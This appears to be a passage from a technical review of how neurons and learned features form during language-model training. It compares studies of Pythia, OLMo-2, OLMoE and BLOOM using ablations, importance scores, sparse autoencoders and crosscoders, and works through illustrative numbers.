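The researchers evidently chose trigrams whose prediction depends on the neuron in the finished model, so some of this rise was inevitable. But that choice didn't require the model to predict the trigrams accurately before it depended on the neuron. The dependence also grows when measured by the loss on ordinary German text, which doesn't involve selected trigrams.

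The published curves combine all 189 trigrams, so they could rise gradually even if each trigram became dependent on the neuron suddenly, at a different time. Separate curves for each trigram would show whether this happened. The gradual rise seems to conflict with the "quantization model" proposed by Michaud and colleagues, in which a language model's abilities consist of many small pieces that it learns suddenly. But Quirke and colleagues don't claim to have refuted that model, partly because a circuit that leaves the loss unchanged may follow different rules from one that lowers it.

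### Why the dependence might form

Later layers come to depend on the German neuron, which is puzzling because this doesn't improve their trigram predictions. Quirke and colleagues suspect that it reduces interference. A language model has to store a very large number of rare trigrams, and superposition predicts that these will share neurons heavily. Unrelated text may then partly activate a German trigram pattern and promote the wrong token. Requiring a signal from the German neuron would prevent this in English text.

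An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce what they observed. Suppose a unit in a later layer receives evidence t from the preceding tokens. t is 2 on a certain German trigram, but interference raises it to 1.5 on some unrelated English text. The German signal g is 1 on German text and 0 on English text. Early in training, the unit computes ReLU(t − 1), and later it computes ReLU(t + 2g − 3).

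| Text | Early activation | Later activation |
|---|---|---|
| German trigram | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated English text | 0.5 | 0 |
| German trigram with the German neuron ablated | 1 | 0 |

The model predicts the trigram as well as before, but it now fails if the German neuron is ablated. The benefit appears only on the English text. A flat loss on German trigrams is therefore compatible with the interference explanation but doesn't support it.

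Researchers could test the explanation by setting the German neuron to the value it typically takes on German text while the model reads English. If the neuron normally prevents false activations, this should activate German trigram patterns and increase the loss on English, and that increase should grow over training. Quirke and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Another explanation is that the model always used information about the language but originally got it from several neurons. As the others lost their ability to detect German, neuron 669 would have become harder to replace. The timing doesn't fit this well. Most of the early German neurons had deteriorated by step 5,000, but at step 10,000 ablating neuron 669 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. However, the later layers may still have been able to identify the language from combinations of neurons that individually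 scored below 0.85, which probes on single neurons can't detect.

### Evidence from larger models

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment on a larger model. Larger, fully trained models do contain neurons that respond to a particular language or kind of text. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse, mostly in the later layers. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small that separates Commonwealth from American English. Neither paper shows when these neurons formed during training.

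Large models may also depend less on a single neuron, as Wang, Di and colleagues found when they compared French neurons.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found another case in which a text's language is easy to identify from a model's activations early in training and harder later. They trained probes to identify the language from the residual stream of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. At step 1,000, the probes worked well at every layer. By step 400,000, their accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but it was about the same as before in the last layers.

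Over the same period, neurons that responded to a concept in one language increasingly responded to it in others. Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that limited capacity pushes the model to share representations between languages. This could be one reason a neuron stops distinguishing languages, but the decline in BLOOM came mostly after step 100,000, much later than in Pythia. Their language probes also used whole vectors rather than single neurons.

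The closest parallel to the second-order circuit concerns grammar. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models learn to match a verb to its subject. For example, the model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and the reverse after "The keys to the cabinet". They examined one run of Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds.

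At step 512, every model got fewer than 2% of such sentence pairs right. By step 2,000, the median score of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and at the end of training it was 91.7%.

The neurons responsible continued to change after the models had learned the task. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons active at the subject by their estimated contribution to the right verb. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests:

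- Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb.
- Copying the group's activations from the plural sentence into the singular one had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the plural verb.

In most runs this group shrank during training, so fewer neurons controlled the choice of verb. The decline was uneven. In Pythia-1B, the group had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, it grew sharply when the training loss spiked.

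Many of the important neurons stayed the same, but the attention heads they acted through changed. In Pythia-1B, 18 of the 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000 were still in it at the end of training. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the information from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and most of the neurons gradually came to act through that head instead.

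Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit for the finished model from 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons come before the head and act as plural detectors. They activate strongly on plural subjects, but only about as much on singular subjects as on words that aren't nouns. Replacing the whole circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb.

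As with German, the model's use of its neurons kept changing while its performance stayed roughly the same. The evidence is stronger here because Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons afresh at each checkpoint and found a similar pattern across several seeds. But they chose neurons by their effect on the verb and didn't measure when each one first became able to detect plurals, so their results don't show whether detection comes long before use in these larger models. The results also don't resolve the question about warm-up, since the models learned agreement close to step 1,430, where Pythia's warm-up ends.

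Yao and colleagues suggest that training first builds a rough circuit from whatever useful features are available, and that this circuit then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialized one. Neither their study nor the German one tested whether the later circuit could form without the earlier one.

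## Surveys of many neurons across checkpoints

Quirke et al. and Yao et al. each followed the neurons for one task, so their results can't show what a model's other neurons were doing. Other researchers have scored every neuron, or every group of neurons, in a model at a series of checkpoints. These surveys give less detail about any one neuron, but they don't depend on picking the neurons that look best in the finished model.

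### Vocabulary kurtosis in OLMo-2

Avrahamy and colleagues calculated the vocabulary kurtosis of the neurons in OLMo-2-7B at checkpoints spanning 4 trillion training tokens. Vocabulary kurtosis is high when a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and hardly affects the rest. They plotted the median for each of the model's 32 layers. The medians start near zero, rise sharply early in training and then level off. The highest values are around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers.

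Random weights should produce a kurtosis near zero at the start of training. A random output vector gives each token a value that is the sum of thousands of small random products. Such sums follow a nearly normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of zero.

A sharp rise in median kurtosis means that a large share of the layer's neurons changed, because the median would barely move if only a tenth of them became highly specific. The levelling off is weaker evidence about concept neurons, which typically rank near the top for kurtosis and could keep forming after the median stopped rising.

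Part of the rise could also come from changes in the unembedding matrix during training. If training made 1% of the token vectors five times as long as the others, even a random output vector would have a kurtosis of about 11, because the long token vectors produce extreme values in almost any direction. Multiplying random vectors by each checkpoint's unembedding matrix would show how large this effect is. The effect can't explain the differences between layers, however, because every layer's neurons go through the same unembedding. Those differences are therefore better evidence that neurons learned to favour particular tokens.

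The layers with the highest kurtosis may not be the easiest to explain. Avrahamy and colleagues split neurons' weights into several high-kurtosis directions and tested whether a written description of each direction predicted what activated the neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 50% of descriptions passed in layers 4 and 8, 71% in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma-2-2B, between 43% and 47% passed in each of the five layers tested, so the middle layers had no advantage.

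The high kurtosis values near the output fit the late SoLU neurons that promote a particular next token. They don't necessarily conflict with the low scores that Foote and colleagues' program gets in late layers, because the program predicts what activates a neuron, whereas kurtosis describes what the neuron writes. A late neuron can depend on a complicated context and still promote a single token.

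### Domain neurons in OLMoE

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured what kind of text a neuron contributes to, which kurtosis doesn't show. It studied three mixture-of-experts models, OLMoE, OpenMoE and Instella, in which a component called the router selects the experts for each token. OLMoE has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight experts per token. Each expert has 1,024 gated neurons, so a layer has 65,536.

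The text came in nine groups. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-form text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code made up the ninth. For each group, every neuron received an importance score:

I = ‖v‖ × √( Σ (p·a)² )

The sum runs over all tokens in the group, where a is the neuron's activation on a token, v is its output vector, and p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the router didn't select that expert. The product p·a·v is what the neuron adds to the layer's output. A neuron whose contributions have lengths 3 and 4 on two tokens and 0 on all others scores √(9 + 16) = 5.

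For each group, Zhou and colleagues listed the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer (4,096 in OLMoE). They then compared lists made from different documents. If code has its own neurons, two lists from separate samples of code should share more neurons than a list from code and a list from Chinese text.

At the first OLMoE checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens (about 0.4% of training), lists from the same group already shared 70.5% of their neurons, and lists from different groups shared 20.8%. In one layer, these are about 2,890 and 850 neurons, while two random lists would share about 256. The gap between the two percentages, initially almost 50 points, stayed between 48 and 50 for the remaining 5 trillion tokens of pre-training and never exceeded 51.5 in the later stages. The gap was 30 to 35 points in OpenMoE and 48 to 49 in Instella.

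Routing alone could produce some of this overlap. If the router sends most code to the same few experts, two lists from code will share neurons because both draw on those experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons to each list, but those neurons were picked at random. The real overlap was 30 to 56 points higher at every checkpoint of all three models, so the same neurons within an expert also tend to appear in both lists.

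The comparison lacks an important control, an untrained network. Even before training, a network would tend to send code and Chinese text to different experts and neurons because their tokens differ, so its lists would overlap more within a group than between groups. OLMoE's public checkpoints begin at step 5,000, but running the same documents through a newly initialized copy would provide this baseline. In finished models, much of the gap remained when the comparison used only tokens that occur in every group, so differences in vocabulary don't fully explain the gap in those models.

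A neuron on a domain's list isn't necessarily interpretable, because the score measures its total contribution, not how selective it is. A neuron that contributes 1 on each of 10,000 tokens scores 100, and so does one that contributes 10 on each of 100 tokens. In the finished OLMoE, only about 28% of the neurons on a typical list were on no other group's list.

The lists also depend on the format of the text. Across six finished models, the lists from free-form and multiple-choice text on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons on average. Some of the "mathematics neurons" found with multiple-choice questions may therefore respond to the layout of the answer options. Reading the text that activates these neurons most, or probing them on text in a different format, would help identify such cases.

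Ablation shows that the neurons on a list matter to the model. Setting the weights of the top 10% of code neurons to zero reduced the finished OLMoE's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 37.2% to 0. Removing a random 10% of neurons reduced it to about 21%, and removing the 10% with the lowest importance across all domains reduced it to 34%. But each ablated model was tested only on its own domain, so the results don't show how specific the damage is. The code list includes neurons that are important for other text too, and removing them might also have ruined the model's mathematics or Chinese.

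### Changing neurons behind a steady division

The gap between domains stayed nearly constant in OLMoE, but the neurons responsible for it changed. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance for one kind of text and compared the rankings from two checkpoints using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation between the first and last pre-training checkpoints was only 0.337. By comparison, rankings from two samples of the same kind of text at a single checkpoint typically had a correlation of about 0.84 in the subset of cases they checked.

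A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose neurons 1 to 4 contribute most to code early in training and neurons 5 to 8 contribute most to Chinese. By the end, neurons 9 to 12 contribute most to code and neurons 13 to 16 contribute most to Chinese. The code and Chinese lists share no neurons at either checkpoint, but every neuron on the final lists is new.

The turnover in OLMoE was less complete than this. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints averaged 0.933 over 33 steps. If each step had changed the ranking slightly and independently, the correlations would roughly multiply to 0.933³³, or about 0.10. The observed correlation across all 33 steps was much higher, at 0.337, so part of the ranking seems to have lasted. However, this correlation covers every neuron in a layer, including the many that contribute little, so we can't use it to work out what share of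 the top code neurons lost their place.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that experts looked more stable than neurons. When they summed the importance of each expert's neurons and ranked the experts, the median correlation between neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints was 0.990, compared with 0.939 for single neurons. Some difference is expected, because increases and decreases among an expert's 1,024 neurons partly cancel out in the sum.

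The contrast is also weaker over the whole of pre-training, because the experts changed a great deal too. Between the first and last checkpoints, the correlation for OLMoE's experts was 0.433, not far above the 0.337 for neurons. In OpenMoE, the correlation was 0.450 for the neuron rankings and only 0.190 for a ranking of experts by how often the router used them.

Stronger evidence for change inside experts comes from cases where routing barely changed. In 240 combinations of domain, layer and neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints, at most 5% of the routing shifted between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. On a separate set of documents, 209 of the 240 met both conditions again. Neurons can therefore gain or lose importance with hardly any change in routing. The 240 are about 4% of all the combinations, so they don't show that this is typical.

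The rankings changed less after pre-training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the median correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. After later stages, including preference training, correlations were above 0.99. This doesn't show that neurons become fixed at the end of pre-training, because fine-tuning normally uses far less text than the roughly 150 billion tokens that separate neighbouring OLMoE pre-training checkpoints on average.

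*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that when a model trains further on text with new facts, it first forms rough circuits for them whose structure changes quickly. The structure then stabilizes, and further training makes the computations within it more efficient. These results concern circuits rather than single neurons, so they need not conflict with those from OLMoE. A circuit's layout could stay the same while the contributions of its individual neurons kept shifting.

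### Why experts can look unspecialized

In *Output Dilution*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) examined 11 checkpoints over the same range of training and concluded that OLMoE's experts never specialize. The study tested whether some experts represent moral content better than others, using 240 pairs of sentences that match in topic and structure but differ in moral content. In one pair, one sentence is about offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, and the other is about offering directions to someone lost in a new city.

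For each sentence, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors of all its tokens just before the experts and passed the average through each of the 64 experts, ignoring the router. A linear probe on each expert's output then classified the sentence as moral or neutral. In the best layer, the average accuracy was 92.1% at the first checkpoint and 93.7% at the last. Even the worst expert in that layer reached 84.4% in the finished model, so there was no small group of "moral experts".

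The study measures how unequal the experts' accuracies are with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal. It never exceeded 0.03 in any layer at any checkpoint, but it can't be large here because accuracies range only from about 50% for guessing to 100%. If five of the 64 experts were perfect and the other 59 guessed, the coefficient would still be only 0.067. The accuracies themselves are much clearer evidence that every expert's output contains the information.

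The five most accurate experts also changed from one checkpoint to the next about as much as expected by chance. Each probe had only 96 test sentences, so an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Small but lasting differences between experts would therefore be hard to detect.

The conclusions of the two OLMoE studies sound opposed, but the studies measured different things:

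| | Zhou and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Single neuron, 65,536 per layer | Whole expert, 64 per layer |
| Subject | Broad kinds of text, such as code and Chinese | Moral and neutral sentences on similar topics |
| Input | Each token goes only to the experts the router selects | Every expert receives the same averaged vector |
| Measure | Size of a neuron's contribution | Accuracy of a probe on an expert's output |

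The most important limitation is probably that the probing bypassed the router. A probe on the full residual stream reached 99% accuracy at its best layer, so the vectors entering the experts very likely already contained the moral distinction. An expert with random weights would probably pass much of that information on, so high accuracy in every expert doesn't show that every expert learned about morality. Without the router, the probes also can't detect an expert that matters for moral text only because the router selects it more often.

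Reblitz-Richardson examined the router separately in the finished model. The largest difference in any expert's routing probability between moral and neutral text was 1.8 percentage points, which the paper calls negligible. But with 64 experts the average probability is only 1.6%, so the difference could be substantial for that expert.

The subjects differ just as much, since code and Chinese share few tokens, while paired moral and neutral sentences share many words. A model could easily use separate neurons for code and Chinese but largely the same ones for both sentences in a pair.

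An expert can also contain specialized neurons without being specialized as a whole. Zhou and colleagues found that in the finished OLMoE, for a typical domain, 17% of the experts contained 72% of the neurons that appeared only on that domain's list. Those experts received 30% of the router's selections on text from that domain, but they still received 17% on other text.

A direct comparison would require importance scores on both the moral and the neutral sentences. If the lists of important neurons from two sets of moral sentences overlapped no more than a moral list and a neutral one, no neurons would be specific to moral content by this measure. If they overlapped clearly more, the neurons would be specialized even though the experts are not.

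### Positional, dead and token-detecting neurons

Surveys of this kind can also show when one type of neuron forms. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. They studied the OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so a neuron counts as active whenever its activation isn't zero. For each neuron, they calculated the mutual information between being active and position:

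I = (1/T) Σ [ f_t ln(f_t/f) + (1 − f_t) ln((1 − f_t)/(1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions, f_t is how often the neuron is active at position t, and f is how often it is active overall. If position makes no difference, I is 0. A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that is active 70% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second scores 0.08, just above the 0.05 threshold for counting a neuron as positional.

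Some positional neurons are "oscillatory", switching on and off repeatedly as the position increases. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten of these neurons are active over similar but shifted ranges that together cover all 2,048 positions.

Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model to see when these neurons form, and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had strongly positional neurons at all three points, but oscillatory ones only at the last. The researchers concluded that learning absolute position requires longer training. Because the checkpoints are far apart, the oscillatory neurons could have formed at any time in the second half of the run, gradually or suddenly.

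Long training doesn't always produce oscillatory neurons. A version of the model without positional encoding, the input that tells a transformer where each token is, had none after 300,000 batches. The OPT models with at least 6.7 billion parameters didn't rely on them either.

The same study counted two other types of neuron, but only in finished models. In some early layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of over 20 million tokens of varied text. Some might respond to patterns too rare to appear in that sample. The model also had 5,351 neurons that detect a particular token or a small group of related ones, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

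We can't tell from these counts whether the dead neurons stopped responding early or late in training, or whether the token detectors formed before neurons that depend on context. Both counts need only a record of when each neuron is active, which Voita and colleagues collected on a single GPU even for the largest model. Repeating them at every checkpoint of a small model would take little compute.

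### What the saved checkpoints miss

In OLMo-2 and OLMoE, broad measures of the whole population settled early. In OLMoE, the importance of individual neurons continued to change long afterwards. How early the broad measures settled is harder to say, because the first checkpoint often comes late:

| Model | First checkpoint | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Before training | 0% |
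| OLMo-2-7B | 1 billion tokens | 0.03% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | 0.4% |
| Model trained by Voita and colleagues | 50,000 batches | 17% |
| OpenMoE | 200 billion tokens | 18% |

The short-lived German neurons in Pythia-70M appeared at around 1 billion tokens, and most had lost their accuracy by 10.5 billion. If OLMoE had similar neurons, they could have appeared and lost their accuracy before the first checkpoint. The timing may not be the same in OLMoE, since the models differ in size, data and learning rate, but the later checkpoints can't rule out such neurons.

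OLMoE also shows how much tracing neurons back from the finished model could distort their history. Zhou and colleagues made new lists at each checkpoint and found that the division between domains was almost constant. But the rankings changed so much that many neurons on the final code list probably contributed little to code at 20 billion tokens. Following only those neurons would have made code neurons seem to form gradually, although code had a distinct set of neurons all along.

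Making new lists at each checkpoint avoids this bias, but the average overlap doesn't show what happens to individual neurons. A neuron that leaves the code list may have switched to Chinese text, become important for every kind of text, or almost stopped contributing. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to track which lists each neuron is on from one checkpoint to the next. OLMoE has 244 public checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps, so they could do this for nearly all of its training.

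## Following learned features instead of single neurons

A researcher who follows single neurons through a training run like OLMoE's sees a lot of turnover, even if the model represents code in much the same way at the end. If a layer represents features as directions across many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, it may be better to follow those directions. Researchers have to learn these directions from the model, and how they do this affects the history they find.

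### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a standard version. For an activation vector x, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

and training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, eᵢ is the vector that detects it, and dᵢ is a vector of length 1 that represents it. The biases are bᵢ and c. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes every active feature.

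Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on German text, so x = (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature per neuron can rebuild x exactly with two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), can do the same with one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the diagonal feature, although neither neuron points in that direction.

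The resulting dictionary depends partly on the autoencoder's random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a penalty like the one above were more consistent across seeds than those that keep only the largest activations.

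Fitting a separate autoencoder to each checkpoint makes the checkpoints hard to compare. If a researcher fits one autoencoder at step 1,000 and another at step 2,000, most features in the second may have no match in the first, even if the model hasn't changed.

The disagreement between seeds is less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The rest have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but they lie in low-dimensional regions that do reappear. Different autoencoders may therefore be using different axes for the same region.

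### Passing one dictionary from checkpoint to checkpoint

Xu and colleagues started each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one, so each feature kept its index, as a neuron does, and they didn't need to match features. They worked mainly with the residual stream at layer 4 of Pythia-410M. The first autoencoder trained on activations from 300 million tokens at step 0, and most of the later ones needed only 15 million.

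Features for single tokens, such as "century", existed at step 0, before any training. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed later. Some features changed meaning during training. One responded at first to every use of "firm", but by the end only to "firm" in the sense of a company.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most in the finished model. At each checkpoint, they scored the feature by calculating the average cosine similarity between the model's vectors for these tokens and subtracting the average for random tokens. Token features scored high from the start. Concept features started lower, rose smoothly and levelled off, so Xu and colleagues concluded that most features form gradually.

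The tokens come from the last checkpoint, so this score has the same bias as tracing the best neurons backwards from a finished model.

The features' directions also changed, and many kept changing after the text that activated them had settled on one meaning. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the vectors of individual words, which in Pythia levelled off only after 100 billion tokens. Both studies measured similarity to the final state. This similarity has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint, so only the timing of the rise is informative.

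Some of the drift in feature directions may come from retraining the autoencoder at every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also ran the series backwards, from the finished model to step 0, and found the same overall course, so the order of training doesn't explain the result. Continuing to train an autoencoder on a single checkpoint would show how far its directions move when the model stays the same.

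Xu and colleagues warn that an index does not reliably identify the same feature throughout training. Features can merge between checkpoints. In one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly pointed in almost the same direction early in training, which disrupted the tracking.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for all the checkpoints together. The same text runs through every checkpoint c, which gives a vector x_c for each. The crosscoder combines these into one list of feature activations and then rebuilds each vector with separate decoder weights:

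f = ReLU(Σ E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

The sum runs over the checkpoints. Column i of D_c is feature i's direction at checkpoint c, and its length shows how strong the feature is there. If the lengths at steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000 were 0, 0.1 and 2, the feature would have formed mostly after step 2,000.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, using two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints around large changes in activations or in accuracy on subject–verb agreement. For Pythia, these were steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between steps 64 and 2,000.

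They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice of the right verb at each checkpoint. Dividing a feature's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all three gives its share there. The table shows four features from Pythia-1B:

| What the feature detects | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
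| The token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features in early checkpoints tended to detect particular tokens, while later ones more often detected grammatical categories. New features also became important after step 2,000, when accuracy had already levelled off. This resembles what Yao and colleagues found for the neurons that control agreement.

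The shares don't show how large an effect is, since effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give the same shares as 1, 3 and 6. They also date changes only roughly. The preposition feature became important at some point between steps 2,000 and 143,000, an interval that covers almost 99% of training. The "man" feature is harder to explain, because it seems to lose its effect and then regain it. Bayazit and colleagues found that features with this pattern were generally less interpretable than the rest.

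Bayazit and colleagues describe features for single languages merging into shared ones in BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. Their published examples don't show particular features merging. A detector for the English word "that" lost importance late in training, but a detector for relative pronouns in five languages was already as important after 6 billion tokens as at the end. Comparing the ten most important features for each language gives better evidence. Languages written in Latin script shared clearly more of these features at the end than after 55 billion tokens, though the overlap had first dipped. The features Hindi shared with other languages were mostly for punctuation and brackets.

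Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports clear thresholds in training time and model size. Both results can be consistent with the gradual formation that Xu and colleagues describe, because a feature can start forming at a definite point and then strengthen slowly.

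### Early-decaying features in Pythia

A crosscoder shares feature activations between checkpoints, so adding or removing one checkpoint can change the features it learns for the others. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter.

They fitted crosscoders to weights instead of activations. Each input was one token's vector in the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints, which for Pythia ran from step 0 to step 143,000. The method needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. For Pythia-1B, the crosscoder had 24,576 features and explained 86% of the variance. It used about 2% of its features for each token at each checkpoint.

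He et al. sorted features by how their decoder lengths changed during training. "Early-decaying" features are, roughly, those that are strong in the first 62 steps and much weaker from step 3,000 onwards. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of features (about 5,900) were early-decaying. One could read this as evidence that the model learns thousands of features and then discards them.

He and colleagues also fitted a second crosscoder to 32 checkpoints of the same model from step 256 onwards, and only 0.02% of its features were early-decaying. Yet most of the decline found with the first crosscoder happens after step 256, in the period both crosscoders cover. Features that peaked by step 128 still had, on average, at least 98% of their peak length at step 256, and 63% by step 3,000. When the researchers measured the first crosscoder's feature lengths only from step 256 onwards, 25.4% of the features still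 counted as early-decaying.

He and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears when the crosscoder includes checkpoints close to initialization. They don't explain why, but the choice of checkpoints may explain it. Nine of the original 32 come from the first 128 steps, when Pythia's learning rate is still below a tenth of its maximum and the token vectors have probably moved little from their random starting values. The loss weights every checkpoint equally, so a feature that reproduces part of those random values improves the reconstruction at nine checkpoints, then shrinks as the vectors move away from them. Such features reduce the loss much less in a crosscoder that starts at step 256.

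Both crosscoders describe the same weights, so neither history is simply false. But a feature that decays early in the first crosscoder isn't evidence that Pythia learned something and forgot it. The evidence for short-lived German neurons doesn't have this problem, because Quirke and colleagues scored each neuron separately at each checkpoint. Leaving out step 0 wouldn't change any score at step 512.

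The share of early-decaying features also differs between models. Nearly all features in Pythia-6.9B persist, and most in OLMo-2-7B emerge late. The study's first checkpoint for OLMo-2-7B is step 150, which could explain that model's lack of early-decaying features.

The timing of the largest overall change is more reliable. He et al. combined six measures, such as how far feature directions rotate, and found that the combined measure peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of 21 crosscoders for Pythia models. The other peaked in the adjacent window. In measures that don't use a crosscoder, the largest movement comes slightly earlier, in the interval ending at step 256 or 512.

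This period includes the end of Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, which may also have shaped the early jump in German neurons. He and colleagues tested its effect on the unembedding by training small models with 31 million parameters. Halving the warm-up didn't change the median step at which features peaked. Changing only the unembedding's learning rate did:

| Learning rate of the unembedding | Median peak |
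|---|---|
| A quarter of the normal rate | Step 128 |
| Normal | Step 64 |
| Four times the normal rate | Step 32 |

Each model was trained only once, and a small shift could have fallen between two checkpoints. The result concerns the unembedding, so warm-up could still affect when neurons form.

Changes in the unembedding matter for studies of neurons in two ways. First, they can alter a neuron's vocabulary projection even if the neuron's own weights stay the same, as with vocabulary kurtosis in OLMo-2. Second, a model can represent information before its outputs reflect it. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could decode the subject's number (singular or plural) almost perfectly from the last hidden state, but the model still chose between the two verb forms at chance level. The smaller Pythia models that failed the agreement task at step 512 in Yao and colleagues' study may therefore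 also have represented the subject's number already.

### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to learned features partly because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four templates to produce sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". For each template, they selected a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on another 40.

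The measure m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all units replaced. Completeness uses the same formula but replaces the circuit and keeps the rest, so a perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0 with everything replaced. A circuit that gives 3.8 on its own and leaves 0.2 when removed scores 0.95 and 0.05.

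According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons wrongly treated the dimensions of an MLP layer's output as neurons. The layer's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together in this output, and its dimensions have no activation function and no privileged basis. Circuits built from the actual neurons were about 100 times smaller.

Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear when calculating the gradient. With this ranking, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers ran the final tests on the unmodified model. Experiments with two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

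The 200 neurons control the choice of verb, but each may also respond to unrelated text, so the circuit may be hard to understand even though it is small. Agreement in template sentences is also a narrow task. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence about what neurons represent from a second task, in which an instruction-tuned Llama model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

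They also point out that autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly, so part of the computation remains unexplained. A single feature can split into several in a larger dictionary, and applying a dictionary throughout training takes extra computation. Their experiments used finished models, but feature splitting and the extra computation matter more when comparing many checkpoints.

### What each unit can show about formation

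The choice between neurons and learned features depends on what a study is trying to date:

| | MLP neuron | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same index at every checkpoint | Same index only if the checkpoints share a dictionary or each autoencoder starts from the last |
| Extra training | None | About 12 GPU-hours for three checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, by Bayazit and colleagues' estimate |
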